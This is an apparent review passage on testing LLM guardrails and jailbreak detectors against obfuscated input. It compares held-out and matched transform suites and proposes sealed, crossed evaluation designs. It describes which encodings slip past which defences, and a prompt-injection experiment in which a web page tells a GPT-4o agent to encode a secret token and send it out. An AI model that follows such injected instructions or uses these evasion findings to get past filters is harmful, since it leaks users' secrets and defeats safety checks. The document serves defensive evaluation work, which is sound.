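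They also set aside a test set of 156 Russian dialogues before development began and scored it only once, after the model was final. Many guardrail papers lack this precaution. Their other three test sets had influenced decisions during development, and they had kept no record of how often they consulted them. On the set-aside dialogues, the guardrail missed 14 of the 156 attacks, or 9.0% (95% confidence interval 5.4% to 14.5%). It caught all 22 prompt injections, and 12 of the 14 misses were jailbreaks.

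The guardrail did much worse on the replies in those dialogues. It flagged 40 of 71 safe replies (56.3%), compared with 4.3% and 19.3% on the two development sets that included replies with comparable scores. Many of the safe replies continued a role-play without harmful content, and Oblakov and colleagues suggest that this unusual style caused the errors. Without the reserved set, they would probably have reported a much lower false-positive rate for replies.

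Reserving a set stops developers from tuning a model to it, but does not make the set independent in other respects. The same team assembled this one. Oblakov and colleagues removed matching texts beforehand but left the set out of their later scan, so its remaining overlap with the training data is unknown. The same removal procedure had left a 21.3% overlap with another benchmark's prompts. The set also sorts attacks by type and not by disguise, so it can't show how the guardrail handles unfamiliar transforms. A reserved suite of new disguises would have been more useful for that.

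### The same audit on DecipherGuard

The disguises used to test DecipherGuard are the same ones that its deciphering layer reverses. Yang and colleagues tested it on ten attacks. Three are these disguises, and the other seven use prompt templates or program code.

The training data overlap as well. Yang and colleagues applied all ten attacks to 1,879 unsafe prompts, fine-tuned the detector on 940 of the resulting texts and tested it on 15,032 others. They split the texts at random within each attack and do not mention keeping the ten versions of one prompt together. The detector may therefore have been trained on a request in Base64 and tested on the same request in Zulu.

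This second overlap probably contributes more to the headline score than the decoders do. Across all ten attacks, the original Llama Guard detected 57.65%. Adding only the deciphering layer raised this to 76.23%, and fine-tuning alone raised it to 92.31%. The two together reached 94.05%, so the decoders added less than two points once the detector had trained on the attacks. (The paper's introduction gives the combined figure as 92.09%.) Replacing the three ciphers with new ones would remove only part of the leakage, because the detector would still face seven kinds of attack it had trained on.

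It is unclear whether the two sides also share code. The defence uses Python's standard Base64 library and Google's translation service, but Yang and colleagues do not name the tools that produced the test disguises. Sharing code makes no difference for Base64, but it might for Zulu, since a translation service may recover the original English more easily from its own Zulu than from a native speaker's.

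### Hard cases

In some common arrangements, it is hard to say whether a suite is independent of the defence's code, tables and transform list.

Two teams may use the same open-source library without communicating. If the library only implements a fixed standard such as Base64, sharing it has no effect beyond the shared transform family. Sharing a library of look-alike letters is a bigger problem, because any character it omits will be missing from both the test and the defence, so the test cannot reveal the gap. Attack templates can overlap in the same way. The training data of HiveTraceGuard-Pro include 19,398 examples that wrap harmful requests in templates from several sources, including PyRIT and garak, two public tools for testing LLMs. An outside tester who builds a suite with garak may therefore use templates that were in the guardrail's training data. It is sensible to treat transforms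 and templates from a shared library as matched and report their scores separately.

Another difficult case is a single author who writes the normaliser and, a year later, the obfuscator. The code and tables may well be new, but the author still remembers roughly which disguises the normaliser handles, so the suite draws on the transform list even if the author never reopens the file. If Górski and colleagues had waited a year between writing their canonicalizer and their attacks, they would have had a milder version of their "partly closed loop". Writing the obfuscator first doesn't solve the problem, because the author then designs the normaliser with those disguises in mind. In either order, it is fair to describe the code and perhaps the tables as separate, but not the authorship.

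Independence is harder to judge when one language model writes both the disguises and the decoders in separate sessions. No file passes between the sessions, and the model has no memory of the first during the second, but both programs reflect the same training. Maisch and colleagues had GPT-4 write 50 solutions to one programming assignment and found that they resembled one another more than students' solutions did. The study covered a single assignment and an older model, and it concerned the structure of programs, not the choice of disguises. Still, it gives reason to expect that a model asked to list text disguises will name many of the ones it would also write decoders for. A developer could easily check this by requesting both lists several times and counting the overlap. The suite shouldn't count as independent until someone does.

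A model used only on the attack side can still add variety. Given open-ended instructions, GPT-4 found changes that Nocte's human designers had not covered. In a preliminary comparison of nearly 50 prompts, Maisch and colleagues found that naming a specific technique changed a program's structure less than asking for code that looked different. A tester who gives a model a list of transforms to implement would also lose this variety, and the suite would be only as independent as the list.

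Finally, a tester may have read the defence's documentation, which often includes the transform list, but not its code. The DecipherGuard paper names all three disguises, and the published instructions inside HiveTraceGuard-Pro list requests hidden in leetspeak or Base64 as attacks. Yang and colleagues classify technical documentation as "grey-box" knowledge, meaning partial knowledge that can help an attacker. A tester who has read the list can copy it, which makes the test too easy, or avoid everything on it, which makes the test harder than if the tester had never seen the list. Neither suite is independent, though the harder one may be useful as an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence.

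Testers can safely read other parts of the documentation, and they need some of them. A tester who doesn't know that HiveTraceGuard-Pro supports only Russian and English might waste effort on Polish prompts, and nobody can label a request as harmful or benign without knowing the policy the guardrail enforces. Developers can supply this information without revealing which disguises their guardrail handles.

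## How scores change on transforms the defence was not built for

A developer can find out how much a defence depends on its transform list by building the normaliser for one set of transforms and testing it on others. Rahman and Kim (2026) did this in *The Framing Gap* with a guard that stops a software agent from leaking a secret.

### Encodings the guard could and could not decode

The agent runs on GPT-4o and has to summarise a web page while holding an invented access token. The attacker controls only the page, and uses it to instruct the agent to attach the token to its summary as a kind of checksum and send both to an outside server. The agent's tools only record what it tries to send, so no data leaves the machine. The guard reads each outgoing message and blocks it if it finds the token.

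Here the obfuscation is in the model's output. The page contains an instruction to encode the token before sending it, so the model acts as the obfuscator, and the guard has to recognise a token instead of a harmful request. Otherwise the problem is the same as for an input filter, because the guard has to undo the encoding before it can match anything.

Rahman and Kim's first guard looks for the token in plain text. Their second adds a normaliser, which strips out separators, decodes Base64 and hexadecimal, and restores reversed text to its original order. They ran 20 trials for each of the six forms the second guard can read, then 20 for each of three encodings they had left out of it: ROT13, a Caesar cipher with a shift of three, and Base32, which is similar to Base64 but has a smaller character set. The table shows how often the token leaked.

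| Form of the token | Can the normalising guard read it? | No guard | Plain-text guard | Normalising guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Yes | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Reversed | Yes | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Hexadecimal | Yes | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| Base64 | Yes | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Hyphens between characters | Yes | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Spaces between characters | Yes | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| **Average of the six** | | **56.7%** | **50.0%** | **0%** |
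| ROT13 | No | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Caesar cipher, shift of three | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Base32 | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Average of the three** | | **33.3%** | **33.3%** | **33.3%** |

In the 120 trials with the first six forms, the token leaked 68 times with no guard, 60 times with the plain-text guard and never with the normalising guard. In the 60 trials with held-out encodings, it leaked 20 times whichever guard was in place.

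The 33.3% is an average over ROT13, which always worked, and Base32 and the Caesar cipher, which never did. The guard caused neither zero. GPT-4o can't write Base32 reliably, and it failed in all ten attempts when Rahman and Kim asked it directly to encode the token that way. It can write the Caesar cipher but did not follow the page's instruction to do so, which they attribute to the instruction's wording. The guard therefore prevented none of the leaks that the held-out encodings could produce. Rahman and Kim would have reported 100% if they had held out only ROT13, and 0%, making the guard look perfect, if they had held out only the other two.

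A held-out leak rate is therefore hard to interpret without the undefended rate beside it. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, the same three encodings produced no leaks without a defence, while a version of the model specially trained against prompt injection leaked in 16.7% of trials. The test was small, so the training may not have made the model worse, but the undefended model's zero leak rate is clearly not a sign of protection.

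This guard is an extreme case of the earlier formula. It matches the token exactly, so it catches every token it restores (*d* = 1) and none that it doesn't (*u* = 0). Recall then equals coverage, and the error of a matched suite is 1 − *c*. A guardrail with a trained detector would usually catch some disguised text without decoding it, so its score would fall less steeply. ROT13 and Base64 are both reversible encodings, so a list of decoders can fail completely on a new transform from a family it already covers.

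The result also depends on the scorer. To count a leak, the scorer has to recognise the token in the outgoing message, whatever its encoding. Rahman and Kim used a scorer that decodes every encoding in the test, including the three that the guard can't. If they had reused the guard's normaliser for scoring, it would have found no token in the ROT13 messages and recorded 20 successful defences. The guard's leak rate on held-out encodings would then have been 0% too, because the scorer would have been unable to decode the same encodings as the guard.

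The transforms were held out but not independent. The same researchers wrote both the transforms and the guard, and they chose the last three encodings knowing that the guard could not read them, which makes the test a mild adaptive attack. The paper acknowledges that the guard's success on the first six forms is "a tautology at one remove".

With 20 trials per encoding, leak rates at the extremes are fairly reliable. Twenty leaks in 20 trials give a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 100%, and no leaks in 20 give 0% to 16%. The rates in between are less precise. In another part of the study, two runs with identical settings produced 51 and 64 leaks out of 160.

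A check on incoming pages still caught the same attack. Rahman and Kim asked GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the pages contained instructions to disclose or encode a secret. It flagged all 30 pages that requested the held-out encodings, because the request itself was in plain language. An attacker could disguise the page as well, but they did not test that in this experiment.

### An earlier benchmark for images

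Image-filter researchers had already tried held-out disguises on a larger scale. *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (Stimberg, Chakrabarti et al., 2023) introduces 22 transforms similar to those people use to get banned pictures past Google's filters. Some lay a pattern over the picture, and one pastes it into a photograph, such as onto a phone screen. The pictures are harmless, and the classifier has to identify which of 16 kinds of object each one shows, such as a dog, a boat or a clock.

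Developers are allowed to train on 19 of the transforms. The main score comes from the other three, and a picture counts as correct only if the classifier recognises it under all three. This imitates an attacker who tries several disguises and needs only one to work. Under the same rule, Rahman and Kim's normalising guard has a held-out leak rate of 100%, because an attacker who tried all three encodings would always succeed with ROT13.

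Even small models recognised disguised pictures very accurately after training on the 19 transforms, but they generalised much less well to the three held-out ones. A ResNet-200 network trained on all 19 did clearly worse on the held-out transforms than larger models trained on none of the 22. The best of those larger models got about 62% of pictures right under all three. Recognising the disguised pictures is possible, because in about 80% of cases at least one of two strong models recognised each disguised version.

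Training on known disguises helped in some cases. Stimberg and colleagues added the training transforms one at a time and found that accuracy on the three held-out transforms rose in jumps, when a new transform resembled one of them, and improved little in between. Transfer also depended on direction. Training on pictures pasted into photographs improved accuracy on pictures pasted onto a blurred background by more than 30 points, but training on the blurred backgrounds improved accuracy on the photographs by less than 10. The number of transforms a defence has trained on is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle the next one.

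The fall in accuracy also reflects the difficulty of the three held-out transforms, which Stimberg and colleagues chose partly because they were hard. They compared this set with all 1,540 possible sets of three, using models that had trained on none of the transforms, and found it among the hardest for every group of models but one. All the transforms were new to these models, so their low scores on this set must come from difficulty. The informal rewriting in the test of HiveTraceGuard-Pro may likewise be difficult as well as unfamiliar, and a held-out score alone can't separate the two effects.

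### When the whole dataset is new

For text, there is more evidence about a related change, in which prompts come from an unfamiliar source. Leave-one-dataset-out testing measures the effect by training on all datasets but one and testing on the one left out. *When Benchmarks Lie* applies this method to about 105,000 malicious and benign prompts from 18 public datasets. It merges two of the datasets because they are so similar, which leaves 17 rounds of training and testing.

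The classifier is linear and takes as input a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a prompt. For comparison, the study also uses ordinary cross-validation, which divides all the prompts at random into five parts and tests on each part in turn, so every large dataset appears in both the training and test data.

A classifier using activations from Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on a new dataset. It scored a random benign prompt above a random malicious one 0.4% of the time in cross-validation and 8.8% of the time on the new dataset.

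| Model that supplies the activations | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on new datasets | Reported gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The smallest model's two AUCs differ by 16.9 points, slightly more than the gap the study reports. The four models score almost the same in cross-validation, but two of them lose about twice as much as the others on new data. The loss also varies by dataset. For six datasets with official test sets, accuracy was between 1.2 and 25.4 points higher on familiar sources than when the whole dataset was left out of training.

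One likely reason is that the classifier learns to recognise which dataset a prompt comes from. Eleven of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so for those the source alone determines the label. A second classifier could identify the source dataset from the same activations 89.1% of the time. But this explanation is incomplete, because in a version of the classifier with more interpretable features, removing 14 that seemed to depend on particular datasets changed AUC by only 0.1 points.

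A new dataset can bring new subjects, a different format, longer prompts and another type of attack all at once, possibly without any disguise, while a new transform changes only how the request is written. A classifier might handle Base64 in every dataset and still fail on emails, or handle every dataset in plain text and fail on reversed writing. The 8.4-point loss therefore doesn't estimate how much a guardrail would lose on unfamiliar disguises. It does show that a guardrail can score almost perfectly on a random split and much lower once the test changes in a way the split didn't test.

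The study also shows that results depend on what is left out of training. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist largely of direct harmful requests. The classifier's average accuracy on the two was 71.1% when they were left out one at a time, but 44.6% when the whole category was left out, apparently because training on one helped it recognise the other. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, leaving out the whole category lowered accuracy by only about a point more than leaving out one dataset at a time. A test of disguises could have the same problem if it held out a Caesar cipher with a shift of three while the detector trained on one with a shift of four.

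Special training methods did little to close the gap. *When Benchmarks Lie* tries seven, and the best adds 0.7 points of accuracy. Stimberg and colleagues tested four algorithms designed to handle changes in the data, and none significantly improved results on held-out disguises, although three of the four were given the disguise used on each training picture. Better tuning might have helped in both cases.

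### New sources and disguised text compared

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests the same types of classifier on both kinds of change to see whether classifiers that run on ordinary processors can replace larger neural models. Its three tests draw on 43,523 prompts, slightly more than half of them malicious, from nine public sources.

The first is a random split of all nine sources. For the second, they trained on four sources and tested on the other five. For the third, they disguised the prompts from the random split with leetspeak, small spelling errors and invisible characters. The table gives F1, with recall in brackets.

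| Classifier | Random split | New sources | Disguised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (decision trees that use word and character frequencies) | 0.968 (95.9%) | 0.412 (26.0%) | 0.948 (94.2%) |
| DeBERTa-v3 (fine-tuned neural model) | 0.963 (95.5%) | 0.645 (47.9%) | 0.684 (86.2%) |
| Gemma-2-2B (fine-tuned language model) | 0.974 (97.1%) | 0.795 (66.5%) | 0.687 (55.7%) |
| Mamba-130M (small neural model) | 0.960 (95.6%) | 0.981 (97.5%) | 0.927 (94.2%) |

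All four classifiers are within 1.4 points of F1 on the random split, but their ranking differs between the other two tests. LightGBM's score drops sharply on unfamiliar datasets but barely changes on disguised text. Gemma-2-2B does better than LightGBM on unfamiliar datasets and much worse on disguised text. The drop in a classifier's score on unfamiliar datasets is evidently a poor guide to its drop on disguised text.

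The second test changes the kind of prompt as well as the style of attack. Its five new sources include AdvBench and HarmBench, which contain direct requests, while the four training sources include large collections of jailbreak prompts. If LightGBM has learned to recognise the typical vocabulary of jailbreaks, it may miss a direct harmful request that lacks it.

LightGBM labelled 2,307 of the 3,196 attacks from new sources (72.2%) as benign with such high confidence that a pipeline designed to send uncertain cases to a stronger model didn't send them. Developers therefore can't assume that a defence will flag unfamiliar input as uncertain.

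The F1 scores for new sources can be misleading because 97% of that test set is malicious. A filter that flagged everything would score 0.985, higher than all four classifiers. Majhi and colleagues credit Mamba-130M with "genuine discrimination" on this test, but its accuracy and recall imply that it flagged about 40 of the 100 benign prompts. It caught more attacks than the others, but with so few benign prompts and so many false alarms, the test is weak evidence that it can tell attacks from ordinary requests in unfamiliar data.

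LightGBM's small loss on disguised text would be impressive if it had never seen the disguises in training. Majhi and colleagues define a procedure that trains on plain prompts and tests on disguised ones, but they also prepared 27,641 disguised prompts for training, and their results table doesn't show which training set produced the 0.948. If that set included disguised prompts, the score shows only that LightGBM can handle the kinds of disguise it trained on. Mamba-130M's training did include disguised prompts, so its 0.927 can't show how it would do on new disguises.

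LightGBM could plausibly do well even without training on disguised text, because the leetspeak step leaves many words in a long prompt unchanged. It changes only the letters a, e, o and s, each with a probability of 0.3, so "water" stays intact about half the time and "tomatoes" about one time in six. A classifier that counts words and short runs of characters can use the words that remain. Such a result wouldn't extend to Base64, which leaves no words intact.

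The two fine-tuned models have almost the same F1 on disguised text but fail in opposite ways. Gemma-2-2B misses 44% of the attacks. DeBERTa-v3 misses only 14%, but its precision and accuracy imply that it also flags roughly four-fifths of the benign prompts. It may have learned to treat odd-looking text as an attack.

### A detector that lost almost nothing

Some defences transfer to new attacks with hardly any loss. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, which protects a developer's hidden instructions to a model. Attackers often try to extract these instructions with a series of similar questions, and AdvGuard looks for such series.

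The defence converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then links the query to the most similar earlier one if their similarity exceeds a threshold. An attacker who keeps rephrasing the same question produces a growing cluster of linked queries. A statistical test picks out clusters with unusually high total similarity, and a neural network classifies each one as an attack or not. The network receives the strength and arrangement of the links but none of the words. A separate detector checks single queries before a cluster has formed.

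Nayan and colleagues tested the network on four families of attack, each made up of the queries from one published method. In each round they trained it on three families and tested it on the fourth, with about 2,000 clusters split evenly between attacks and benign activity. It detected every attack in three families and 99.9% in the other, for a mean recall of 99.98%, with no false alarms.

The four families probably give this network similar input, because they all try to extract hidden instructions and all send many related queries. A method that rewords its questions automatically and one that refines them from the model's replies can use different words and still produce similar clusters. "Family" here means the method that generated the queries, not a kind of disguise, so a new family need not change the feature that AdvGuard relies on.

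The statistical test also supports this. It compares clusters with one another and is not trained on examples of attacks. On three sets of ordinary conversations mixed with attacks, its recall was at least 99.7%, although it flagged up to 6.7% of benign queries. If a filter can find nearly all the attacks without training on any family, the network loses little when one family is left out of its training.

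The held-out test also seems to have been easier than the main one. When Nayan and colleagues mixed the same four kinds of attack into streams of benign queries, AdvGuard's recall ranged from 91.1% to 100%, and it flagged up to 3.4% of benign queries. A detector is unlikely to be better at catching attacks it has never seen, so the difference presumably comes from how they built the two tests. The 99.98% is good evidence that the network does not depend on the quirks of one attack method, but weaker evidence of how often AdvGuard would catch a new method in use.

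Changing the obfuscation might affect the system far more. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that its similarity measure can make it less sensitive to heavily obfuscated queries in varied styles. If an attacker sent one question in Base64, the next in ROT13 and a third backwards, the system might not recognise them as related, and the cluster would never form. Applying held-out transforms to the queries of all four families would show whether this happens.

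The characters-per-token filter of Zychlinski and Kainan transfers for a comparable reason, since all five of the transforms it was tested on break up ordinary words. In both cases, transfer is easy when a new attack leaves the same trace as the old ones, and it should fail when the attack removes that trace. A normaliser's decoders have much less in common, since a Base64 decoder can't reverse ROT13. The more a defence relies on separate decoders, the less its score on known transforms should predict its score on unknown ones.

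### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests the same guardrail on both a matched suite and disguises written by people who had not seen its transform list. Rahman and Kim come closest to the first half of this comparison, but they also wrote the held-out encodings. The AdvGuard test used other researchers' attacks but did not vary the disguise. In software plagiarism, Maisch and colleagues tested Nocte on both matched changes and changes that GPT-4 devised, but GPT-4's disguises were also weaker.

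If a guardrail scored 95% on its own suite and 65% on someone else's, the gap might only mean that the other suite is harder. This problem affects several of these results, and adding an independent suite would not remove it. Oblakov and colleagues avoided it for training data by retraining the same detector without the wrong-keyboard-layout transform. This method doesn't measure the effect of a developer's choice of transforms, because the tester still has to decide which ones to include.

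A crossed design would separate the two effects. Two teams, A and B, would each build a guardrail and an obfuscator without seeing the other's work. A third party would supply harmful and benign prompts, so that neither guardrail had trained on them. Each obfuscator would disguise the same prompts, and each guardrail would be tested on both resulting suites. The recall figures below are invented.

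| | Suite from team A | Suite from team B |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail from team A | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Guardrail from team B | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Guardrail A does 0.30 better on its own team's suite than on the other, and guardrail B does 0.15 better on its own. The average home advantage is therefore

[(0.95 − 0.65) + (0.90 − 0.75)] ÷ 2 = 0.225

If suite B were harder for both guardrails by the same amount, guardrail A's difference would grow and guardrail B's would shrink equally, so the average would stay the same. A generally better guardrail would have higher scores across its row, which would also leave the average unchanged. The average therefore isolates the benefit of facing disguises from a guardrail's own team. This holds only if the effects are additive, which they may not be when scores approach 0 or 1.

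The teams should measure false positives in the same way and record each normaliser's coverage on each suite. If guardrail A's coverage fell from 1 to 0.6 between the suites, missing decoders would probably explain most of its drop in score. If coverage hardly changed, the detector would more likely be the cause.

A home advantage near zero would suggest that matched suites predict performance on other people's disguises reasonably well, at least for teams like these. If both teams had included Base64 and look-alike letters because everyone does, that overlap would explain the small advantage, and an attacker who used less common disguises could still do much better. Two teams are also too few for a general estimate. With five teams, each guardrail would face four outside suites, and the spread among those scores would show how much the result depends on who wrote the disguises.

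## How to build an independent obfuscation suite

A crossed design needs two teams that have each built a guardrail, and most developers have only their own team. They can still build a suite that depends little on the defence if they make each choice before anyone sees the information that could bias it.

### The order of work

The developer first writes a threat model that states who the attacker is, what the attacker knows and where the text enters. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026), for example, assumes an attacker who submits published jailbreak prompts and has no access to the detector. For disguises, the threat model should also name the languages and the route the text takes. A guardrail that reads scanned letters will never receive invisible characters, because printing removes them.

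The next step is to list candidate transform families. Good sources include published taxonomies, research on evading spam filters and plagiarism detectors, and records of what users actually type. The defence's code, documentation and bug reports are off limits. The list should be longer than the suite needs so that someone can pick families from it at random. Testers who choose for themselves tend to pick transforms that are easy to program or that they expect to defeat the guardrail.

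People without access to the defence's code then write the transforms. Keeping the transforms in a separate repository with its own permissions is safer than relying on a promise not to look, particularly if the writers use a coding assistant, which may search every file it can open and reproduce the normaliser's table without anyone noticing.

The writers record where the idea for each transform came from, who wrote it and when, and which version of which table or library it uses. ELOQUENT (2025), a contest in which teams write texts to fool detectors, similarly lets participants change the suggested prompt but requires them to report the change. These records matter most for look-alike letters. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) normalises text with a table of Cyrillic, Greek, full-width and stylised Latin characters. The records can show whether a tester took such a table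 from the same public list as the developer.

Someone other than the defence's developers then randomly splits the families into a development group and a sealed group. The developers can use the development group freely but never see the sealed one. All settings of a transform, such as the different Caesar shifts, go into the same group. The two groups also need different payloads, so that no request appears in both.

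Tehabsim and colleagues' experiments show why a detector's results on a family its developers have worked on are a poor guide to its results on other families. They studied MTK, a detector that compares a model's internal activity on a prompt with its activity on 1,600 reference prompts, half of them malicious. They replaced 200 of the malicious references with prompts built like an attack called SAA. With Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of eleven other attacks fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. With Mistral, the average for the other eleven fell from 47.2% to 9.5%, and detection of SAA also fell.

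The developers freeze the defence, including its threshold and random seeds, before anyone opens the sealed group. For MTK on Llama-2, Tehabsim and colleagues set two thresholds, each intended to flag 5% of benign prompts. One, based on curated instructions, caught 96.5% of attacks on average but flagged 23.6% of real users' benign prompts. The other, based on real users' prompts, caught 57.0% of attacks and flagged 5.4% of real users' benign prompts. A developer who could choose the threshold after opening the sealed group could report either detection rate.

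MTK draws its reference prompts at random, so its results depend on the seed. On Mistral, detection of SAA ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the draw. Tehabsim and colleagues compared the seeds in MTK's public release with about 50 others. By average AUC, the released seed ranked first for three of the four models and second for the other. They draw no conclusion about why MTK's developers chose those seeds. Fixing the seed in advance, or reporting results for several, avoids doubt about whether a seed was chosen for its results.

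The team then runs the frozen defence once on the sealed group and keeps the raw output for every text, so it can correct scoring mistakes without a second run. If the developers change the defence after seeing the results, the sealed families become development families, and any new claim needs a test on new families.

Finally, the team publishes an overlap table alongside the scores. The entries here are invented.

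| Transform family | Group | Handled by the defence? | Shared tables or libraries | Attacks caught | Benign texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | Development | Yes, with a decoder | Python's standard library | 97 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| Look-alike letters | Sealed | Yes, with a table | None, but 61% of substitutions appear in both tables | 71 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| Inserted spaces | Sealed | Only in training examples | None | 84 of 100 | 19 of 100 |
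| Reversed text | Sealed | No | None | 22 of 100 | 3 of 100 |

The team fills in the third and fourth columns after the run, when comparing the two sides can no longer influence either. The completed table shows that look-alike letters were sealed but hardly new to this defence, and that reversed text is the only family the defence was not prepared for. Beneath the table, the team should note who wrote the transforms and what those people knew about the defence.

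### Strengths and combinations

Many transforms have an adjustable strength, such as the share of letters they change. Majhi and colleagues' leetspeak changes each eligible letter with a probability of 0.3, which leaves "tomatoes" intact 17% of the time. That figure would be 59% at a probability of 0.1 and 1% at 0.6. A detector that relies on whole words could pass at 0.1 and fail at 0.6, although both tests would be called leetspeak.

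A reasonable approach is to fix a range of obfuscation strengths in advance, divide it into three or four bands, draw the same number of texts from each band and report the results for each band separately. The range should stop where the target model can no longer read the text. A tester who searches for the strength that the guardrail handles worst is running an adaptive attack.

Attackers can also apply one transform after another. Twelve families give 132 ordered pairs, and the order can change the result. For example, a normaliser that decodes Base64 and then checks for reversed text will recover a sentence that was reversed and then encoded, but not one that was encoded and then reversed, because reversed Base64 does not decode to anything sensible. Some combinations are useless. Applying ROT13 twice restores the original text, and converting Base64 to capitals destroys the payload.

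A small suite could include about 20 randomly drawn pairs of transforms, after removing broken pairs by a rule set in advance. Pairs are worth including because the only combination Górski and colleagues tested changed more label decisions than any single transform once their canonicalizer was on. They should not count as extra families, because a pair of familiar transforms mainly tests whether the normaliser can undo several steps in the right order. A pair counts as sealed only if both of its transforms are sealed.

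### Counting families, not prompts

A suite can hold thousands of prompts but very few distinct cases. For example, Tehabsim and colleagues used 500 prompts from the public SAA dataset. SAA puts a request into a template and adds a suffix, a string of characters found by automated search. All 500 prompts make the same request and vary mainly in the suffix.

They therefore built a replacement, SAA-850, which combines the same template and suffixes with 850 different requests. They also tested those requests without the suffix. The table gives MTK's detection rates.

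| Model | Original set, one request | SAA-850 | SAA-850 without the suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 11.4% | 11.2% | 93.5% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 96.9% |
| Mistral | 100% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Vicuna | 2.6% | 1.8% | 6.7% |

The request made almost no difference to detection, which the original set could not have shown. On the two Llama models, nearly all the difference came from the suffix. Tehabsim and colleagues did not retune the suffixes for the new requests, so these figures measure detection, not whether the attacks would work. SAA-850 has 850 requests but is still a single family, and its prompts tend to be caught or missed together, as do those in the original set. On Llama-2, lowering the threshold slightly increases detection of SAA from 11.4% to 100% and raises the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6%.

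Survey statisticians have a standard formula for samples that come in clusters like these. With *k* families of *m* prompts each, the number of independent prompts that would give an equally precise average is

*km* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

where *ρ* measures how alike the results within a family are, from 0 for no more alike than prompts from different families to 1 for identical. MTK's detection rates for twelve attacks on Llama-2 run from 3.4% to 96.3%, and that spread implies a *ρ* of roughly 0.4. With twelve families and *ρ* = 0.4, ten prompts per family are worth about 26 independent prompts. Raising the number to 500 per family, or 6,000 in all, brings this to only 30. More prompts do make each family's own result more precise, and around 100 per family is a sensible compromise. Beyond that, effort is better spent on new families.

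The same reasoning limits what a perfect result can prove. Suppose the team calls a family caught if the guardrail flags at least 90% of its attacks. If the guardrail would miss a share *q* of all families, the chance that it catches all *n* families in a random sample is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* that makes this chance 5%:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For twelve families, this gives 22%, so a guardrail that catches all twelve could still miss more than a fifth of the families attackers might use.

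| Families tested | Upper bound if all are caught | Upper bound if one is missed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 86% |
| 6 | 39% | 58% |
| 12 | 22% | 34% |
| 29 | 10% | 15% |
| 59 | 5% | 8% |

Even these bounds are too generous, because they assume a random sample of the families attackers use. No complete list of those families exists, so testers choose from disguises they have read about and can miss ones that attackers find by searching for whatever gets through. Tehabsim and colleagues similarly note that their confidence intervals cover chance variation within the attacks they tested but not untested strategies.

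A team can also easily inflate *n*. If it counted the 25 possible Caesar shifts as 25 families, it would get an upper bound of 11% from what is really one family. *Overview of the Author Obfuscation Task at PAN 2018* (Potthast, Schremmer and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem in a contest between programs that disguise an author's style and "verifiers", which judge whether two texts have the same author. Some verifiers were near copies of others, and a team could have raised its obfuscator's score by submitting many versions of a verifier that its own obfuscator could fool.

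They solved this by giving similar verifiers less weight. They measured the correlation between the errors of each pair of verifiers. Each verifier's weight was 1 divided by the sum of its correlations of at least 0.5, including its correlation of 1 with itself. A suite could weight families in the same way if every family disguises the same payloads. If three Caesar shifts had correlations of 0.9 with one another and below 0.5 with every other family, each would get a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + 0.9 + 0.9), or 0.36. Together they would count as 1.07 families. The method doesn't work for a guardrail that catches everything, because there are no errors to correlate. The team would then have to use errors from other detectors or group the families by how they work.

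### Why an average can mislead

MTK's average detection rate over the twelve attacks on Llama-2 is 57.0% if each attack counts equally and 51.3% if each prompt does, because some attacks contribute 500 prompts and others as few as 19. Neither average predicts the rate an operator would see, which depends on the mix of disguises in real traffic. MTK catches about 3% of requests translated into Zulu, but about 94% of those disguised with AutoDAN, a method that evolves jailbreak templates. Nobody appears to have measured the real mix, but results for each family let operators calculate an average using their own guess.

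Averages can also make a narrow improvement look broad. Mady and colleagues built a detector of AI-written text and tested it on RAID, a public benchmark with twelve kinds of attack. Normalising the text before classification raised detection from 11.05% to 96.98% for look-alike letters and from 1.12% to 96.98% for invisible spaces, but brought no gain on the other ten attacks. If results on those ten stayed the same, the average over all twelve would rise by 15 points, and a reader who saw only the average could conclude that the detector had become more robust in general.

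### Separated roles at PAN

The contest that Potthast and colleagues describe is part of PAN, a workshop series on text forensics that began in 2007. PAN runs shared tasks, in which the organisers set a problem and teams submit software to solve it. In several of these tasks, some people produce the disguises and others do the detection. None of the tasks in the table tests a jailbreak guardrail, but they are practical examples of this separation.

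| Task | Who wrote the disguises | What they knew about the defence | What the defence's builders knew about the disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author obfuscation, 2018 | Participating teams, with seven obfuscators from three years | Four verifiers, which PAN named in advance and linked to their code | Nothing, since the 44 verifiers dated from 2013 to 2015 |
| Detecting AI-written text, 2024 | The organisers (eight collections) and ELOQUENT (six) | The kind of task, but probably not the finished detectors, because both contests ran at once | The organisers' training articles, but not the part they held back |
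| Detecting AI-written text, 2025 | The organisers and five ELOQUENT teams | The published methods and results from 2024 | That unknown obfuscations would appear, and the results from 2024 |

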